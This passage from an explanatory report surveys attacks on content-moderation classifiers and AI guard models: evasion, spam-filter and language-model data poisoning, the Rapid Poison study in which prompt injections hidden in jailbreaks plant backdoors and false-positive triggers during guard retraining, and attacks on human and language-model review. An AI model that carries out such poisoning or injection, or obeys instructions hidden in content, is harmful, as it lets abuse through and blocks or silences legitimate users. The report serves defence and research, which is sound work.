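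When the researchers had full access to the guard model, the attack succeeded in 76 to 86 percent of these tests. They could also choose which violation the guard would report. One guard labelled about 80 percent of the pictures aimed at it as the type of crime they had selected, either violent or sex-related. If a service automatically bans users for such labels, the victim could lose their account as well as have the request blocked.

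Pictures made to fool one guard model fooled the other three less than 4 percent of the time. A company that keeps its guard model private is therefore better protected from this attack than one that uses a public model unchanged. By contrast, *Bugs in our Pockets* reports that a change to an image that confuses one hash function often confuses others.

Simple image processing before the check helped only a little. In one set of tests, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 78 to 71 percent, and smoothing reduced it to 61 percent. Shi and colleagues had not designed the pictures to survive this processing, and an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

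### Defences against attackers who adapt

An operator who finds that altered items are getting through can lower the threshold. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.9, a classifier catches 300 of 1,000 altered violating images and flags 100 of a million innocent ones. At 0.7, it catches 700 altered images but flags 3,000 innocent ones. The lower threshold therefore adds 2,900 false alarms for 400 extra catches, or about seven per catch. If attackers respond by altering their images a little more, the classifier may again catch only 300, but it will still flag 3,000 innocent images. The operator therefore has to measure the benefit again once attackers have had time to respond.

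Adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data, can raise detection without such a large increase in false alarms. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, classifiers generally improved when trained on more kinds of alteration, and they blocked most attempts that used methods absent from the training data. But those methods came from the researchers' own collection, and human attackers later found others. Adversarial training is worth doing, but a high score on known attacks is weak evidence that a classifier will detect new ones.

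Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and one external classifier together stopped more jailbreaks than two external classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for combining scores using the same data on which they measured success, which inflates the result, although equal weights did nearly as well. The test also used recorded attacks that were made without knowledge of the combination. The later test with human attackers is better evidence because they could look for a prompt that got past both detectors.

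Hiding the matching threshold is easy but gives limited protection. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can make a larger change than necessary, and the attack by Jain and colleagues worked at every threshold they tried. Hiding the whole model gives more protection, at least for guard models.

Rate limits, which restrict how often someone can query a system, could be very effective against some black-box attacks. Jain and colleagues needed 800 hash calculations for each step and a few hundred steps for most pictures, so a picture that took 300 steps would require 240,000 calculations. Nobody can enforce a limit on a phone the attacker owns, but if each calculation required an upload and the service allowed 100 a day, the attack would take more than six years. A limit on each account is not enough, because attackers could spread the work over many accounts or work out the alteration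 on their own computers using a similar hash.

Account-level signals are harder to defeat by changing the content. Meta says it looks for suspicious combinations of behaviour and account data, and for people who return after a ban. Someone who alters a picture can still reveal themselves by contacting many children or opening one account after another. Account-level signals also produce false positives, as in the No Kings case, and a hijacked account can make its owner look guilty. It is safer to use these signals to prompt human review than to ban accounts automatically.

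### Effort, detection and real offenders

Laboratory success rates don't include the attacker's working time. The testers who found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's earlier design reported working an average of 27 hours. The only universal jailbreak found in the next system in the table took 100 hours. Real attackers might need longer without the feedback the testers received, but they only need one success, which they can share with others.

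An attack can also get past the classifier but leave the attacker with less accurate answers. Cunningham and colleagues disguised a set of difficult science questions in two ways. Claude Opus 4 answered 74 percent correctly without a disguise, but only 49 percent with one disguise and 32 percent with the other. Someone who can't tell which answers are wrong would have trouble using the results.

Most tests also allow failed attempts without consequences. On a real platform, a detected upload of an abuse image can lead to a locked account and a police report. Even with a 90 percent success rate per image, someone sharing 20 images would have only about a 12 percent chance of getting all of them through, if the outcomes were independent.

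Many offenders don't seem to use sophisticated evasion. Most of the abuse imagery Google reports matches known material, so many people still share copies that hash matching recognises. But Google's reports can't include anyone who evaded detection, so they don't show how common evasion is. Other offenders avoid the image classifier altogether. Advertisers on Meta's platforms, for example, ran harmless-looking ads that led to abuse material elsewhere. Meta responded by examining where an ad leads as well as what it shows.

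## Experiments on poisoning the training data

An attacker using evasion has to alter every new item because the classifier stays the same, whereas poisoning causes the operator's own training to build mistakes into the classifier.

### The attacker's problem

Suppose that an operator has a clean training set *D* and that an attacker can add a set of examples *P*. Training chooses the model settings θ that give the lowest total error on all the data. The attacker wants those settings to score highly on a goal *G* of their own:

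θ(*P*) = the θ that minimises Error(θ; *D* ∪ *P*)

choose *P*, with at most *k* examples, to maximise *G*(θ(*P*))

The attacker controls only *P* and must predict how it will affect training, which is hard without knowing the rest of the data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a study of an older type of classifier, assumes that the attacker knows both the training data and the learning algorithm. It describes this assumption about the data as generally unrealistic, so its results represent the worst case. A real attacker might collect similar data and practise on that.

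The goal *G* determines the kind of attack. In general degradation, *G* is the total number of mistakes, and the attacker may hope that the operator switches the classifier off. In a targeted attack, *G* is the number of mistakes on a chosen item or subject, such as posts about one company. In a backdoor attack, *G* is the number of mistakes on inputs that contain the attacker's trigger, which can be a phrase or a topic. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

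An attacker can poison a classifier with wrong labels, for example by adding abusive posts labelled as harmless to the training data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) explains that correctly labelled examples can also mislead a classifier. Suppose that 100 training posts mention a certain drug, and that half of them sell it while the other half warn against it. The classifier has to use the rest of each post to tell them apart. An attacker then adds 150 genuine sales posts, all correctly labelled, so rechecking the labels would reveal no errors. Now 200 of the 250 posts that mention the drug are violations, and the classifier may start to treat the drug's name alone as a sign of a violation.

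### Poisoning a spam filter

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues published an early test of this idea on a widely used classifier, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Their attack emails were spam, and the filter's owner would label them as such, but they also contained thousands of ordinary words, which the filter then learned to associate with spam.

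SpamBayes gives each word *w* a spam score:

score(*w*) = *N*ₕ × *N*ₛ(*w*) ÷ [*N*ₕ × *N*ₛ(*w*) + *N*ₛ × *N*ₕ(*w*)]

Here *N*ₛ and *N*ₕ are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data, and *N*ₛ(*w*) and *N*ₕ(*w*) are the numbers that contain the word. Suppose there are 5,000 of each, and that a fairly rare word appears in 20 legitimate emails and two spam emails. Its score is 0.09. If the attacker sends 101 emails that contain the word, its score rises to 0.83. A common word that appears in 500 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails also starts at 0.09, but the same attack raises it only to 0.23, because there is far more clean evidence about it. (SpamBayes also smooths these scores, which the example ignores.)

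With this filter, adding one word to an attack email doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never makes an email look less like spam. The attacker therefore does best by including every word that the victim's legitimate mail might contain. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim can send a whole dictionary. Someone who wants to block a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, needs only the words likely to appear in it.

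The filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail after training on 10,000 ordinary emails and 101 attack emails, which used a list of 90,000 common words from internet newsgroups. The attack emails made up only 1 percent of the messages but a much larger share of the text, because they were so long. At 2 percent of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails together. In the attack on a single email, an attacker who guessed 30 percent of the email's words changed how the filter classified 60 percent of the 20 targets. This took 300 attack emails for an inbox of 5,000.

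### The finding about 250 documents

Later studies of language models also tended to measure poisoning as a share of the training data. For a model trained on a large part of the web, even 0.1 percent is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the absolute number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, among others.

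The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models generally received more text. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

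Twenty times as much clean text did not dilute the attack, probably because clean text provides almost no evidence about a phrase that rarely occurs in it, just as the spam filter had little evidence about rare words. The researchers also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

The figure of 250 doesn't transfer directly to content classifiers, mainly because their training examples need labels. A language model learns to continue text, so a single planted document can contain both the trigger and the behaviour the attacker wants. A classifier's labels usually come from moderators, user reports or other programs, so the attacker has to get the right text in front of whoever assigns the label and then get the label they want.

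Clean data may also make an attack harder. Someone who wants a classifier to reject ordinary questions about law has to counteract the harmless legal questions in the training set, and would probably need more poisoned examples if there were more such questions. A small training set makes the attack easier, since 250 poisoned examples would be more than 4 percent of a set of 6,000.

In another experiment, which is closer to classification, Souly and colleagues trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. A guard model makes a similar choice when it blocks or passes a request. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. However, the attacker wrote both the request and the answer, which is like choosing the label of a classifier's training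 example as well as its text.

Neither experiment shows that a backdoor would survive everything a developer does before release, because the researchers didn't put their poisoned models through realistic safety training. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and the speed varied with how the researchers had planted it.

Many guard models are adapted language models, so it also matters whether size affects vulnerability. Bowen and colleagues trained 24 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2 percent were harmful. The larger models mostly learned the harmful behaviour faster, though the trend was reversed in the Gemma-2 family. These models generated text instead of classifying it, but the result is no reason to assume that larger guard models are safer from poisoning.

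### Hiding one misogynistic comment

In *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation*, Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues (2025) tested a targeted attack on classifiers that detect misogyny. The attacker wants the classifier to pass one particular comment, and looks for "opponents", existing training examples that push the classifier away from the right answer on that comment. A harmless comment with similar wording might be one. The attacker then adds these examples to the training set again, either unchanged or paraphrased. The attack uses no trigger phrase and doesn't require the attacker to invent any text.

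On two datasets, a small fraction of malicious examples in the training data could change the classifier's verdict on the target comment while hardly affecting its performance on other comments. The attack also transferred between models, so someone who can't inspect a platform's classifier could choose the examples using their own model.

An operator could remove exact copies automatically, but paraphrases of ordinary comments would be much harder to find. The attack's narrow aim also limits the damage. Someone who wants to post a different insult every day would have to poison the data for each one and wait for the platform to retrain. The attack would suit a group that wants to spread one slogan or copypasta for months.

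### Rapid Poison

Guard models need frequent retraining because people keep finding new jailbreaks, and this gives attackers an opportunity to poison the training data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked Rapid Response, a method they say is part of Anthropic's safeguards for its more capable models. Huang lists both Princeton and Anthropic as affiliations. Before publishing, the team informed the companies it thought its findings might affect.

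Rapid Response starts when the operator notices that a jailbreak got past the guard model, for example because a check of the AI's answer shows it was harmful. A single example isn't enough to train on, so a language model writes several variants. The operator labels all of them unsafe and retrains the guard on them together with harmless requests. The guard can then recognise similar jailbreaks, ideally soon after the first one.

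An attacker can therefore contribute to the training data by getting caught. They can't influence the harmless examples or choose any labels. Their submissions must also work as jailbreaks, because the operator checks this before using them.

Huang and colleagues got around these limits with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for a language model in material it is supposed to process. The hidden instructions have no effect while the operator tests the jailbreak. When the operator asks a model to write variants, the instructions make it output text chosen by the attacker. The pipeline labels everything the model writes as unsafe, so the attacker gets wrongly labelled examples without access to the labels.

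The simulated operator trained Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard model from Meta, on 6,000 examples. Half were generated jailbreaks and half were harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The jailbreaks came from three known methods, with 300 originals per method and about three variants per original. The attacker corrupted 18 originals from one method. Their variants made up about 1 percent of the training data, or somewhat less because the injection didn't always work.

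In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the expansion step turned each original, corrupted or not, into about three training examples. The 18 corrupted originals were 2 percent of the 900, and their variants were at most about 2 percent of the generated jailbreaks, so the attacker's share of the unsafe examples didn't grow. Huang and colleagues nevertheless write that the step amplifies the attacker's influence and that one input can turn into hundreds of training examples. The step mattered because it let the attacker replace jailbreaks with other text after the operator had checked them.

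#### False positives

To cause false positives, the attacker makes the model write harmless requests that share some feature, such as a subject or a format. These requests appear in the guard's training data only with the label "unsafe", so the guard learns to treat the feature as a sign that a request is unsafe. The table shows how many harmless requests the guard blocked after this training.

| Feature the attacker chose | Harmless requests blocked with that feature | Harmless requests blocked without it |
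|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice format | 100% | 0–23%, depending on format |
| JSON, a data format | 100% | 0.1–8%, depending on format |
| One academic subject (average of five attacks) | 77.8% | 4.7% on other subjects |
| The name "ChatGPT" | 98% | 19% of those that named Claude |
| Programming tasks from a standard test | 100% | 0% of general requests |

The block rate varied a lot by subject. The poisoned guard blocked 98 percent of questions on professional law and 96 percent on econometrics, but only 47 percent on high school biology. Without poisoning, it blocked almost none. The format attacks also worked on a second set of exam questions that the attacker hadn't used, so the guard had learned the format and not just the questions.

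The attack on the name "ChatGPT" shows how an attacker can limit false positives to requests that mention the target. When the attacker used artificial requests that mentioned ChatGPT, the guard also blocked 48 percent of requests that mentioned Claude. When the attacker instead added the name to real WildChat requests, the figure fell to 19 percent. The training set then contained very similar requests with both labels, and the name was the main difference between them. But this method requires the attacker to know, or guess well, where the operator's harmless examples come from.

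Results for harmless requests in general are less clear, though all the reported blocking rates are high enough that they would make the guard useless. Huang and colleagues report that up to 88 percent of these requests were blocked with 1 percent of the data poisoned, but also that 39 to 50 percent were blocked across four test sets with 5 percent poisoned.

An operator would probably notice the less precise of these attacks quickly. Anthropic's latest tested system refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, so refusals would rise almost a hundredfold if a retrained guard started blocking 4.7 percent of harmless requests on subjects the attacker hadn't chosen. The increase might be smaller for ordinary traffic, because the 4.7 percent is an average from exam questions, and subjects related to the target pushed it up. Attacks on a rare format or a single product name would be harder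 to spot.

Somebody might use such an attack against a competitor, since a guard that blocks every mention of a company's product would make an AI service useless to that company's customers. The attack could also help people who want to misuse the service, if complaints about false alarms lead the operator to raise the threshold for blocking.

#### False negatives

Huang and colleagues found a way to cause false negatives even when the attacker can only add examples labelled unsafe, a restriction that should make this much harder. The attacker chooses a concept, such as Harry Potter, and collects harmless requests that mention it. They delete the mentions and get the remaining text into the training data labelled unsafe. The training data then contains this kind of text labelled unsafe without the concept, while the concept itself appears only in harmless text. The guard learns to treat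 the concept as a sign of safety, so the attacker can later add it to a harmful request to get it through.

Poisoning 1 percent of the training data gave a guard a backdoor triggered by requests for help with an AI image generator. The guard missed 96 percent of 100 harmful requests that contained the trigger. It missed 98 percent when the trigger named a tool that had never appeared in the poisoned data, so the backdoor responded to the idea rather than the exact words.

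The Harry Potter version made the guard miss 87 percent of harmful requests, compared with 6 percent for a guard trained on clean data. The poisoned guard also missed 55 percent of a set of jailbreaks that a language model had rewritten with a Harry Potter theme. The clean guard caught all of them, so the rewriting alone did not disguise the jailbreaks. Inserting the characters' names without rewriting the jailbreaks had much less effect, with the poisoned guard missing 14.7 percent and the clean one 5.3 percent.

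The researchers call the strength of this backdoor surprising. Harry Potter appeared in at most three of the harmless conversations used for training, which gave the guard very little to learn from. They hypothesize that the guard had already learned to associate the concept with harmless text from the far larger body of text on which Meta first trained the model.

The backdoor also worked without Rapid Response. When the researchers put the altered requests straight into the training data at the same rate, the guard missed 62 to 63 percent of harmful requests and 94 to 100 percent of jailbreaks. They also planted the backdoor in Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller model. A platform that trains on posts its users report could be similarly vulnerable if attackers can get harmless posts of their choice labelled as violations. Having a moderator read each post before labelling it would make this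 much harder, as long as the harmless posts look harmless.

#### Limits of the simulation

These results come from a reconstruction of the pipeline, not a company's live system. The simulated operator had one language model confirm that each jailbreak worked and another write the variants, and no person read the originals or the output. A reviewer who saw a multiple-choice question about contract law among the supposed jailbreaks would probably have been suspicious. The researchers used Google's Gemini models to write the variants because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused the task, so a company using a different model might see a different success rate for the injection.

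The training set was also small. If an operator trained on 600,000 examples instead of 6,000, an attacker would need about 1,800 corrupted jailbreaks to reach 1 percent. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the absolute number may matter more than the share, in which case 18 could still be enough for a rare trigger. *Rapid Poison* doesn't test this for guard models. Testing it would be the most useful next experiment, because it would show whether collecting more data protects an operator.

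The attacker in the simulation could submit 18 corrupted jailbreaks without consequences. A real service might ban an account after the first, but the operator would still have that jailbreak and would probably want to train on it.

#### The two defences tested

Huang and colleagues first had another language model inspect every jailbreak before the pipeline expanded it. This model missed 10.3 percent of the corrupted jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of 300 clean ones. At that miss rate, about two of 18 corrupted jailbreaks would get through, and an attacker would need to submit about 175 to get 18 through. The model missed 24.1 percent of the version that was hardest to detect, so 75 submissions would be enough.

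The inspector also tried to remove the hidden instructions and keep the rest of the jailbreak, but usually failed. In 35 percent of the jailbreaks it had correctly flagged, it deleted everything, and in 56 percent it left traces of the injection. The operator could discard everything the inspector flags, which would lose only 3.8 percent of the clean jailbreaks. But an attacker could then add an obvious injection to a new jailbreak so that the operator never trains on it. Having a person rewrite flagged jailbreaks would be safer.

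The second defence replaced the model that writes the variants with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in data. False positives on professional law fell from 98 percent to zero. This was the best result of any defence in the study, but the researchers tested it only against the attack on that subject, using fixed text they hadn't adapted to the new model. They expect a persistent attacker to get through, and cite work in which such attackers beat supposedly near-perfect defences more than 90 percent of the time.

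### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Spammers have tried to poison email filters for years. Webmail providers let users mark a message as "not spam", and their filters learn from these votes. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes how spammers used bots to control large collections of hijacked accounts and mark their own messages as "not spam". It reports that the false votes let the senders' internet addresses keep sending spam for longer. In 2010 Microsoft sued a spammer and several of his companies, accusing them of manipulating its filters with votes from phony accounts (Virus Bulletin, 2010).

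Google faced the same attack on a larger scale. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of his anti-abuse work at the company, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as legitimate. Gmail recorded at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that attackers try to poison large classifiers, but Bursztein doesn't say how many reports each attempt involved or whether any of them changed what the filter let through.

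Antivirus companies have a related problem because they share samples of malicious software with one another. If a company adds a rival's sample to its own list without checking it, and the file is harmless, its product may delete that file from customers' computers. In August 2015 two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, told Reuters that Kaspersky had deliberately tricked products from Microsoft, AVG, Avast and others into treating harmless files as malicious. They alleged that it did so partly to punish smaller rivals that it believed were copying its work, according to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. The alleged campaign peaked between 2009 and 2013, according to a summary of the Reuters report in Dark Reading's *Reuters: Kaspersky Denies Sabotaging Competitors' AV* (2015).

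Kaspersky denied the accusations in a statement quoted in domain-b's *Kaspersky Lab hit with accusations of faking malware to harm rivals*, saying it had "never conducted any secret campaign" of the kind. It suggested that the story drew partly on a 2010 study in which it had openly created false positives to expose weaknesses in the industry. Its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, said the company had itself been a victim of such attacks. The head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose firms that blindly accepted their rivals' data.

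The allegation of sabotage comes from two unnamed people and remains unproven. There is better evidence for the experiments, since Kaspersky acknowledges its own study. The experiments exploited the same kind of trust that platforms place in shared lists of abuse-image hashes.

### Protecting the training data

Data provenance means recording where each training example came from, who or what labelled it, and which versions of the classifier were trained on it. This record doesn't stop an attack by itself, but it makes most other defences possible. If an operator finds an injection in a caught jailbreak, they can use the record to trace the variants that came from it and whatever else the same account submitted. None of the studies measured how much provenance helps. It would help little against spammers who vote from thousands of hijacked accounts, because each vote would appear to come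 from a genuine user.

Filtering the training data has produced both the best and some of the worst measured results. Nelson and colleagues tested each new email by training a small spam filter with and without it and comparing the mistakes on a set of known emails. They discarded any email that made the results clearly worse. This method caught every dictionary-attack email and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam emails. But it couldn't identify emails aimed at a single future message, because they didn't visibly worsen the results on the known emails. It would probably also miss the attack on individual misogynistic comments, which hardly affected how anything else was classified.

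The test also requires more computation with large models. Retraining a spam filter on 20 emails takes almost no time, but retraining a guard model once for each of 3,000 generated jailbreaks would be impractical. An operator could instead test whole batches, such as everything derived from one account, and look more closely at any batch that makes the guard worse.

Limiting each source's influence takes little effort. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. This works well against attacks that need many examples. Suppose a filter learns from a million votes a week and the attacker needs 1 percent of them. With a limit of five votes per account, they need 2,000 accounts instead of a handful. But in *Rapid Poison*, 18 submissions were enough, so even a limit of one per account would require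 only 18 accounts. People sell accounts on underground markets, and Bursztein believes that limits of this kind have fuelled that trade.

An operator can also compare the new classifier with the old one on the same traffic before letting the new one make decisions. Suppose the old classifier blocks 500 of a million harmless requests, and 1,000 of the million concern law. If the new classifier also blocks 98 percent of the legal requests, it blocks about 1,480 in total, nearly three times as many, which anyone watching the total would notice. If only 100 requests concerned the attacker's subject, the total would rise to about 598, which could be mistaken for normal variation. Comparing the two classifiers subject by subject would reveal this smaller attack too, because the share of requests blocked on that subject would jump from almost none to nearly all.

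Before release, a new classifier must correctly judge a clean test set of known attacks and normal content, which Bursztein calls a golden dataset. Nobody should be able to add to this set through the channel that supplies the training data. In *Rapid Poison*, training continued until the guard reached at least 90 percent accuracy on a validation set. The poisoned guards passed this test, which covered all three jailbreak methods but also included corrupted jailbreaks.

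Even a clean test set finds only the errors it covers. Ten harmless questions on every subject would have exposed the attack on professional law, because the guard would have blocked nearly all ten law questions. Backdoors are harder to find because the operator doesn't know the trigger. An operator could combine each known jailbreak with a few hundred different topics and check whether any topic makes the guard let it through. This might have uncovered the Harry Potter backdoor if the topics had included Harry Potter, or perhaps a related subject, since the backdoors responded to ideas as well as exact words. None of the studies described here tested this.

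The dictionary attack raised the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike, so Nelson and colleagues tried resetting the classifier's thresholds after each round of training. The filter then no longer classified any legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all the real spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

Delaying retraining gives people time to inspect new data and notice suspicious patterns, such as a group of new accounts that all submit similar jailbreaks. However, it defeats the purpose of Rapid Response, which is to close a gap before many people have used it. An operator could compromise by blocking close copies of a new jailbreak immediately and retraining the guard a week later. Attackers could evade the block by rephrasing the jailbreak, so some attacks would get through in the meantime. None of the studies measured how many attacks a delay would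 prevent or how much misuse it would allow.

If poisoning gets through, the operator can roll back to an earlier version of the classifier. This works quickly when the poisoning causes false positives, because users complain about them. But the earlier version doesn't recognise jailbreaks found since, so the operator then has to remove the attacker's examples, which requires good provenance records, and retrain on the remaining data. A backdoor may go unnoticed for months, and by then every stored version might contain it.

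Continuing to train on clean data isn't a reliable way to remove a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' tests, one backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 training steps. An operator who suspects a backdoor would do better to start again from a version trained before the attacker could contribute anything, although that date may be hard to establish.

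## Attacks on review systems and how to secure them

An attacker can target the people who check flags, the tools they use or the files kept on each case to get a wrong decision from a platform without fooling or poisoning its classifier. Many of these files exist only because a person has to review the case. For example, a user who appeals may have to send a passport, and a flagged family photo stays in a queue until someone opens it.

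| What a review system holds | Who might want it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged private photos and messages | Blackmailers, bribed or curious staff, foreign governments | Expose or threaten the people in them |
| Identity documents from appeals | Criminals outside the company | Commit fraud or demand a ransom |
| Tools that suspend or restore accounts | Outsiders with a stolen login, bribed staff | Take over an account or silence its owner |
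| Reviewers' decisions | Organised false reporters, dishonest contractors | Get a critic banned or mislabel training data |
| Thresholds and detection rules | Spammers and offenders | Keep their content just below the score that triggers a check |
| Lists of known material | Authorities that want to widen them, anyone who can add an entry | Get a political or innocent picture flagged at every company that uses the list |

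Employees and contractors can reach some of these things in the course of their work, so keeping outsiders out is not enough.

### Identity documents at Discord

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an intruder might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. A contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). The intruder, who wanted a ransom from Discord, may also have taken names, contact details, messages to support staff and some training materials.

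The break-in began on 20 September and lasted 58 hours, according to Windows Central's *Hackers infiltrate Discord's ID checks, and it's bad news*. Discord says the intruder got in through 5CA, a customer service contractor, but 5CA denies that its systems were involved. Posts on social media claimed the intruder had stolen more than two million images, but Discord rejected that figure, according to The Express Tribune's *Discord notifies 70,000 users after third-party data breach exposes government ID images* (2025).

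An age check with more false positives gives thieves more documents to steal, because people rarely have a reason to send a chat platform their passport unless a check has failed to identify them as adults. Under the checks that Discord announced in 2026, software identifies most adults automatically, and the rest must scan their face or upload an ID to avoid the restrictions for teenagers, according to EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026).

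Deleting documents quickly limits how many an intruder can find. In a small test with another outside company, Persona, Discord allowed storage for up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026). If a contractor receives 500 IDs a day, an intruder would find 3,500 if each is kept for seven days and 182,500 if each is kept for a year. About 1,200 more would arrive during a 58-hour break-in, and a seven-day limit would not protect those.

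### Twitter's internal tools

On 15 July 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and others, and used them to advertise a bitcoin scam. The scam brought in more than $118,000, and the hackers' leader was 17, according to National Law Review. According to Fox Business' *Twitter hackers trick employees by posing as IT workers, NY probe finds*, the hackers had phoned Twitter employees, pretended to work for the IT department and tricked them into giving up their logins for internal tools.

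New York's financial regulator found that these tools let the hackers "take over any Twitter user's account", according to IT World Canada. Some employees need this kind of access, for example to return a hijacked account to its owner. But each additional employee who has it is another person attackers can try to trick by phone. The regulator also criticised a lack of leadership and Twitter's failure to deal with the new risks of remote work, according to Hinshaw's *NYS DFS Publishes its Investigative Report of the Twitter Hack* (2020).

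An earlier case at Twitter involved the company's own staff. In 2019, US prosecutors charged two former employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors alleged that in 2015 Alzabarah had looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts, including those of critics of the Saudi government. Alzabarah had left for Saudi Arabia, but a jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. Better protection against phone scams would not have helped, because the two men had their own logins.

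### Campaigns of false reports

Filing false reports requires no special access, because platforms let anyone report content. In December 2021, Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and other critics of the government. Its members had filed hundreds or even thousands of complaints against some targets to get them removed from Facebook. Meta's announcement is good evidence that such campaigns exist, but it doesn't show how many of the complaints succeeded.

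Meta's cross-check programme gives extra protection to some likely targets of mass reporting, including human rights defenders and dissidents. In October 2021 the lists behind this protection held about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* (2024). Meta has since added a system meant to make everyone eligible for a second review, with ranking based on factors such as the severity of the penalty and the likelihood of a mistake.

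The lists also need protection, since a dishonest employee could add a friend to delay the removal of the friend's posts. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add someone. Now any employee can request an addition, but only a designated group can make it, and Meta checks once a year whether the entries still qualify.

### Instructions hidden in the content

A human reviewer will probably be suspicious of a post that tells reviewers to approve it. But a language model receives the platform's rule and the post as one stretch of text, so it may follow an instruction in the post as if the platform had written it. The attacker only has to control something the model reads, such as a caption, a profile or text inside an image.

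Appeals are especially exposed to attack. The Oversight Board wants users to be able to explain themselves, but if a language model decides the appeal, a guilty user can put instructions for the model in the explanation. Ignoring what users write would defeat the purpose of the appeal.

Hidden instructions in the *Rapid Poison* experiment led a guard model to block nearly all harmless questions about professional law. But the instructions manipulated a model that was writing training examples, not judging posts, so the result doesn't show how often a language-model reviewer would follow such instructions.

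An operator can limit the damage from a manipulated reviewer by having one model judge the post alone and another judge it with the user's explanation, then sending the case to a person if the verdicts differ. Honest users with a good explanation would reach a person, and so would many attackers. Instructions inside the post itself could still sway both models.

### Controls with measured effects

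Most experiments with reviewers examine honest mistakes, but some of their results also apply to dishonest reviewers. For example, if reviewers can see each other's votes, one dishonest vote may lead others to vote the same way.

Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, tested with the Dutch National Police whether experts agree more when they can see earlier votes. One expert had already classified 2,031 images and videos as child abuse material, animal pornography or other. Two more experts then classified 1,000 of them without seeing earlier votes and 1,031 with the votes visible. Agreement was 89.4 percent when the votes were hidden and 97.1 percent when they were visible.

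Some agreement would happen even if the reviewers guessed, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.670 without visible votes and 0.893 with them. The first figure implies that chance alone would have produced about 68 percent agreement, mainly because one category was much more common than the others.

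The higher agreement doesn't mean the reviewers made fewer mistakes. The researchers had no separate answer key and defined the right answer as three matching votes, so reviewers who copied an earlier mistake would have counted as correct. The two groups also contained different files, which could explain part of the gap. Still, Rottier and colleagues found a sign within the second group that earlier votes influenced later ones. One reviewer agreed with earlier votes slightly more often when voting third (98.0 percent) than when voting second (96.2 percent).

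Whether reviewers can see each other's votes matters for security if one of them is corrupt. Suppose a bribed reviewer votes to add an innocent photo to a list of abuse images, and two colleagues must also approve it. If each colleague independently has a 10 percent chance of approving it, the photo is added 1 percent of the time. If seeing the earlier votes raises each chance to 30 percent, it is added 9 percent of the time. Hiding the votes has little downside for the platform, although the Dutch reviewers said that seeing them provided useful support from colleagues.

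Some evidence also supports the use of planted test items. In the blood-cell experiments, images with known answers reduced misses when reviewers got feedback and rare cases appeared often enough. The same items can expose a reviewer who approves everything. If a reviewer wrongly clears one violation in ten, 20 planted violations have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one mistake.

A reviewer bribed to clear one spammer's posts would probably pass this test, because the planted posts come from someone else. Planted items can also be hard to disguise. TSPA points out that reviewers may need to look at a user's history, so the platform would have to make that convincing too. Old cases that once involved an immediate danger pose a similar difficulty.

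### Controls based on general security practice

The reasons for the next group of controls come from general security practice and from incidents such as those at Twitter and Discord, not from experiments with review teams.

Least access means giving each person only the data and permissions their task requires. A reviewer who checks whether a post breaks a rule doesn't need to be able to change the owner's email address, and a contractor who checks ages doesn't need to keep the passport. The attack on Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot suggests that automated support needs the same limits.

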